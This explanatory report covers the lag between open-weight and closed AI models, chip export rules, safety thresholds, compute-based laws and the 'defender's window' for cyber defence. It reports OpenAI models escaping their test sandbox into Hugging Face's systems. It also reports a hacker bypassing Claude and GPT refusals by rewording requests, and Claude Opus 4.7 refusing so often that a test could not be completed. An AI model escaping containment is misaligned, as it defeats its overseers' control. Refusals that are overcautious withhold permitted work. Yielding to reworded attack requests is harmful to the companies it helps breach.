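Export controls already restricted the sale of advanced American chips to China, but Chinese developers could still rent them in other countries. On 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department blocked much of this access with a rule. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), described the rule as preventing companies from getting round the existing limits.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing significant computing power to a company that has its headquarters or parent company in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 rates about 15,800, so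 the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together. A developer could rent small amounts from several unconnected sites, but training one large model requires chips that work together.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The government is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the rule or grant many licences.

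The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If each new model is equally far behind the frontier at release, the average lag is the lag at release plus half the interval between releases. Moving from six months to twelve would add three months to the average lag, provided no other open-weight developer released a more capable model in between. The lag would grow more if each new model also arrived further behind.

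Moonshot wants the government to relax the rule, so it has a reason to emphasise the harm. Ho also expects Chinese developers to get some compute through smuggling and, in the longer run, from better domestic chips. The rule is still one of the clearest reasons to expect the gap to widen in 2027, because it directly affects the companies that make most of the leading open-weight models.

### Who pays for open weights

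Lambert thinks money will matter more than technical skill. A closed developer can charge a premium for its best model and spend the revenue on the next one. When a developer publishes its weights, other companies can host the model and compete on price. Lambert expects Chinese open-weight labs to face funding trouble as early as late 2026, and expects this to affect their models three to nine months later.

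Closed developers need customers to keep paying that premium. SemiAnalysis considers GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. If enough customers agree and switch to cheaper models, closed labs could lose some of the revenue that funds their lead. Lambert also expects governments and companies that don't want to depend on a single supplier to find new ways to fund open models.

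A developer with other sources of income can release weights without depending on them for revenue, as Amazon did with Ergo. Ergo scored below Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it hasn't narrowed the gap, but it limits how far the gap could grow if the Chinese developers stopped releasing weights. Amazon and other American developers also aren't subject to the limits on remote access for Chinese companies.

Ho points out that the future gap depends partly on which companies choose to release their models' weights. A developer with frontier-level compute could nearly close the gap by releasing the weights of one model. But Alibaba, which releases most of its models, keeps the best ones closed. Meta, once the leading open-weight developer, reportedly planned a closed model for its next generation, then said it would eventually offer open versions.

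### Forecasts for 2027

The forecasts below come mostly from people who didn't specify a benchmark or a cut-off, so the last column supplies a test for each.

| Forecast | Source | Gap | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding trouble from late 2026 slows Chinese open-weight labs three to nine months later | Interconnects | Wider | Their average lag on the ECI is still four months or less in the third quarter of 2027 |
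| Moonshot's major releases come at least a year apart if it loses remote access to chips | Unnamed sources in The Business Times | Wider | Moonshot loses access and still releases two major models in 2027 |
| The most likely lag is six to nine months | Lambert | Steady | The average lag on the ECI in 2027 is under six months |
| The gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much before 2028 | Epoch AI | Steady or wider | The average lag on the ECI in 2027 is under two months |
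| Open-weight models keep pace on established benchmarks | Interconnects | Steady | They fall more than six months behind on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Open-weight time horizons catch up with closed ones | Extrapolation of Mozilla's growth rates | Narrower | Closed horizons are still at least 1.5 times as long at the end of 2027 |

Lambert's forecast of six to nine months already looks high beside Epoch AI's four-month average for early 2026. It fits better with Epoch AI's stricter six-month estimate and with CAISI's eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Whether the forecast proves right will depend on the measure used, so anyone testing it should choose one in advance.

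He also predicts that American open-weight models will slowly regain users from early 2027, naming Google's Gemma 4, Nvidia's Nemotron and Arcee AI's models as examples. They could regain users without any change in the gap, because a widely used model needn't be the most capable one.

The most extreme forecast concerns AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches a similar date for full recursive self-improvement but says the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could appear. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. If a second assessment in late 2027 found Anthropic still improving at about 1.9 times the old rate, that would be evidence against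 compounding, but not against the original speed-up.

If the gap widens in 2027, which developers fall further behind, and on which tasks, will help identify the cause. Chip controls should slow Chinese developers but not Amazon. A shortage of private data should widen the gap on professional work before coding. Faster research inside closed labs should leave every open-weight developer further behind, including those with plenty of chips and money.

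## Capability thresholds in law and company policy

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or government has decided in advance to require new safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* names twelve companies with policies that set such thresholds, including Amazon, Meta and Nvidia, which also publish model weights. None of the twelve is Chinese, although Chinese developers make most of the leading open-weight models. A threshold therefore usually takes effect on a closed model first, and an open-weight model with the same ability may arrive some months later from a developer that has no such policy.

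### From test to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and the company tests its models against them. If a model reaches High, OpenAI won't release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

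OpenAI's 2025 framework didn't specify what the safeguards for the Critical level would be, according to the online analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI had to work them out in August 2026. During internal security tests, its models had broken out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, early evidence suggested that a new model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking.

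OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. From 7 August, it monitored all use of Astra with tools. Staff are expected to stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert from the monitors is a false alarm.

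On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it two days later with stronger protections, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). The release came 27 days after the first finding that Astra might be Critical.

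OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company also acknowledged that limiting Astra's hacking capabilities would block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Other developers try to act before a model reaches the threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn the company if a model could reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. Anthropic has gone further and acted on a forecast. One of its thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. On 9 November, the company said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic said the next day that it had met the threshold because of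 what it expected from future models.

All three companies largely judge for themselves whether their models have reached a threshold. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of Google's policy, calls this a weakness because outsiders have little power to hold the company to account.

### When a rival has no safeguards

All three companies' policies allow for the possibility that a rival will release a similar model with weaker protection. Google's framework addresses this most directly. When deciding whether a model is safe enough to release, Google may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other public models. If a similar model is already available with few safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own adds little risk.

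OpenAI may also relax its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it.

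Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced that commitment in February. The company argues that if it paused alone, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

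The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model, one that could compress two years of past AI progress into one, in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety case. It must then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

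If an open-weight developer with weak safeguards were close behind, neither situation in which Anthropic commits to wait would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and at least one competitor would lack a strong safety case. A short lag can therefore remove a closed developer's commitment to wait, even before the open-weight model exists.

The policy doesn't prevent Anthropic from pausing anyway, as an April revision made explicit. It did so on 30 November, when it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

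Companies have a good argument for considering rivals' models when setting safeguards. If anyone can download a model that builds working exploits, refusing to build them with a closed model stops few determined attackers and inconveniences many defenders. But the argument applies only to abilities the open-weight model has. For instance, GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits wouldn't justify weaker safeguards against long attacks on whole networks, where the best closed models still lead.

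### Laws that count computation

A compute threshold is based on how many arithmetic operations a developer used to train a model, regardless of what the model can do. Developers can estimate that number before training starts, and underperforming on a test doesn't lower it. This makes compute a convenient way to decide which developers a law should cover.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach.

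The Act exempts developers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence from preparing some of the technical documents it requires of others, unless the model poses systemic risk. The exemption may not cover models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released under its own licence.

California's SB 53 sets its compute threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers above the threshold must publish safety information when they release a new model and report critical incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, in which they define their own capability thresholds and explain how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe.

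Company policies don't have to use either legal threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models subject to the EU Act, says that the company's separate Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds.

Training compute is a poor guide to a model's capability. The table compares Epoch AI's compute estimates with ECI scores. In the table's compute units, the EU threshold is 10 and the California threshold is 100.

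| Model | Access | Training compute, in units of 10^24 operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Closed | 21 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Closed | 33 | 142 |
| GLM-4.7 | Open weights | 4.4 | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open weights | 4.2 | 146 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 500 (speculative) | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open weights | 5.8 | 148 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 66 (speculative) | 150 |

Kimi K2.5 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 but used little more than a quarter of the compute, which puts it below the EU line while GPT-4 is above it. All three open-weight models in the table fall below the EU line, although they score higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is well above it. Only Grok 4 passes the California line, and its score is indistinguishable from Kimi K2.5's within Epoch AI's margins of error.

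Epoch AI gives no compute estimate for Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5, but a standard approximation gives a rough figure for newer models:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters active at a time × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per active parameter for each token, about two to make the prediction and four to learn from the error. GLM-5 has about 40 billion active parameters, and Z.ai trained its base model on 27 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.5 × 10^24 operations. This estimate is below the EU threshold, but it leaves out post-training.

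Kimi K3.1 Pro is larger, with about 104 billion active parameters. It would cross the EU threshold after about 16 trillion training tokens. If Moonshot used 27 trillion, as Z.ai did for GLM-5, training compute would be about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. Reaching California's threshold would take about 160 trillion tokens. The best open-weight models have therefore probably started to cross the EU threshold while remaining below California's.

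Lowering the compute thresholds would cover more of the capable models, but also more weak ones, because compute doesn't measure how efficiently a developer used it. Distillation and extra post-training make compute an even less reliable measure of capability, since both can greatly improve a model with a small share of the compute used to train the original. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold partly addresses this, but someone has to test a model and find the danger first, and by then thousands of people may have downloaded it if its weights are open.

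### Whom the American commitments cover

The United States relies mainly on voluntary agreements at the federal level. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a White House scheme for reviewing leading models for hacking risks reportedly covered only certain closed ones in August 2026.

Companies signed a broader set of commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with President Trump on 29 September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026).

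Google, Meta and Nvidia have published weights for some models, so the agreement covers some open-weight developers. But the six don't include Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek or Amazon, which makes Ergo.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wants legislation to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposes mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators based inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. American law could impose these on closed developers in the United States, but it has much less influence over a company in Beijing that publishes weights online. If the rules slowed only the American developers, open-weight models would lag less and defenders would have less time to prepare.

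### How long the preparation window lasts

Thresholds on closed models can keep a dangerous skill from most attackers only until someone publishes weights for a model with the same skill. On this view, the thresholds provide time to prepare, equal to the lag between closed and open-weight models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, a set of proposals from October 2026, calls this period a "defender's window".

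In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as AISI estimates, models with similar abilities would become downloadable between August and November.

The estimate was about right for building exploits, where GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview after about four months. For long attacks, the window has already lasted almost eight months.

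An average lag may not hold after a sudden jump in capability. Rivals may take longer than usual to discover the method behind the jump, but they can also catch up faster. The ability to build exploits, for example, spread in about four months, while the earlier trend implied 11. Planning for the shorter lag is safer because preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late.

The argument also assumes that closed models keep the skill away from attackers, which they don't always do. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker who claimed to be doing authorised security testing and used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than a thousand sessions, Opus flagged nine policy violations and GPT-5.2 flagged one, and the hacker got past every refusal by rewording the requests. For skills like these,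 the window may start to close the day the closed model comes out.

Defenders may also need more time than the lag between closed and open-weight models gives them. Suppose they find a serious flaw and publish a fix at once, and every two months half of the systems still vulnerable get it. After four months, 25% of systems are still vulnerable, and after seven months, about 9% are. If finding the flaw and writing the fix takes two months, those figures rise to 50% and 18%. A longer lag helps in this example, but even seven months leaves many systems exposed.

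Defenders gain time to prepare only once they can use the new model. The organisations that Anthropic selected for Mythos Preview could begin work in April, but a hospital or small software company outside the programme couldn't. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of the safety nonprofit SaferAI argues that a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week but a hospital can't.

If closed developers stopped releasing new models while open-weight developers kept releasing them, a dangerous skill might first reach the public in a downloadable model, without an earlier closed release to give warning. Closed developers could still warn governments and give selected defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but this would depend on their willingness to share what they had found.

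### Relative gaps and fixed dangers

The size of the gap can't show whether an open-weight model is dangerous. Suppose a model becomes able to do serious harm at an ECI score of 155. The best closed model starts at 159 and gains 14 points a year, while the best open-weight model starts at 151 and gains 10.

| | At the start | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 159 | 166 | 173 |
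| Open-weight model | 151 | 156 | 161 |
| Gap | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Lag | 7 months | 9 months | 10 months |

The open-weight model falls further behind throughout the year but crosses the danger level in less than five months. Someone who tracked only the gap between the two models would think the risk was shrinking.

Real models have followed a similar pattern. On the ECI, DeepSeek R1 was about a month behind the closed frontier when it was released, and Kimi K2.6 was more than six months behind in late May 2026. But K2.6 scored about 12 points higher than R1, so it was more capable in absolute terms.

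The relative gap still matters when attackers and defenders use AI against each other. A defender with a better closed model may find and fix flaws before an attacker with an open-weight model can exploit them. In its framework, Google expects automated defences and social adaptation to limit the harm from stolen models with hacking skills, but considers defences against some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats hard to build. A growing lead for closed models could therefore reduce the danger from hacking much more than the danger from these weapons.

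This is a reason to set separate thresholds for each kind of harm and to define them by what a model can do. A rule such as "open-weight models must stay six months behind" would allow a dangerous model as long as closed models were even more dangerous.

### What open weights provide

Any restriction also has to be weighed against the benefits of open-weight models, which include privacy, control, and research that requires access to the weights. AISI warns about the risks of these models but also uses them for safety research of this kind.

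Mozilla gives examples of needs that closed developers have little commercial reason to serve. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that supplied them. Farmers in East Africa use a model that runs on their phones without a signal to diagnose disease in cassava leaves. These models are far less capable than Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a threshold aimed at dangerous abilities could exempt them.

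The case for more capable open-weight models is strongest in security. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which tried to investigate with leading American models, but those models' safeguards stopped them from helping. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead, Axios reported. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that a system that stops one attack can then help stop millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated and says the industry shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities.

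The lack of refusals that helped Hugging Face would also help an attacker. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with possible harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. A verification programme like the one Anthropic runs for Mythos could give defenders access without removing safeguards for everyone, but the developer would still decide who counts as a defender.

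### Testing and staging a release

Governments could require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights. A closed developer can retest its model every few months and add safeguards if it finds new dangerous abilities, but an open-weight developer has to decide once whether to publish. The test therefore needs to cover what others could do with the weights later, including removing refusals, training the model further and giving it a better harness.

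These later changes can matter a great deal, as GPT-5.3 Codex's results with a higher token limit showed. A model that stayed below a capability threshold in a cautious test at release could cross it a year later without any change to its weights. Regulators could leave a large safety margin, but that would also block many harmless models.

Testing also works only where someone can enforce it. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. The Next Web cites Stanford researcher Graham Webster as saying that China's AI rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. A testing requirement in Europe or the United States could stop a company from offering a model there, but it couldn't recall copies people had already downloaded from elsewhere.

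A developer can instead give defenders a head start. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a planned two weeks and let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments first. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and says its GLM models have found more than 2,400, including over 1,000 of critical or high severity. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

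A two-week delay lengthens a four-month window by only about an eighth. A delay of several months would help more, but only if no other developer published an equally capable model in the meantime. A developer that waits also loses users to competitors, so a long delay probably requires an agreement among developers or a law that covers them all.

### Filtering data and restricting use

A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data so the model never learns it. Refusal training only teaches a model to decline requests, and AISI finds that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily.

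In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering didn't noticeably hurt performance on unrelated tasks, and the models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge with up to 300 million tokens of such text. But the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might find what the filter had removed.

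Filtering is probably less effective against hacking. A model needs to understand software flaws to write safe code, and it can learn to exploit them through practice. Z.ai used post-training alone to sharply improve GLM-5.3's ability to build exploits, and a well-funded attacker could try the same with a filtered model.

Governments could also restrict how people use open-weight models by regulating hosting companies, which rent the largest models to many of their users. Criminals will ignore a licence that forbids hacking, but a host could monitor requests and close accounts much as a closed developer does. OpenAI's October proposals would require hosts, as well as developers, deployers and users, to secure the systems they control.

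That would leave out anyone who has enough hardware or uses a host in a country without such rules. It would also become less useful as smaller models improved. OpenAI also has a commercial interest here, since many of these hosts compete with it by offering cheaper models.

### Preparing defences

Uren thinks governments should assume that everyone will eventually have a model like Mythos on their desk, and should spend less effort on guardrails and export bans than on fixing weak systems. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a similar call to prepare. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defences.

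Better defences help whichever model an attacker uses, and they don't require China's cooperation. They also remain useful if the estimate of the lag is wrong. But Uren admits the work will be "a heavy lift". Many organisations run old software they can't easily replace, and open-source projects often lack the staff to fix the flaws that AI finds.

Publishing a fix can even help attackers for a short time. GLM-5.3, for example, turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks. Defenders who find flaws faster therefore also need to install fixes faster, and buying another AI model won't speed up installation at a hospital that has to test every update on its medical equipment.
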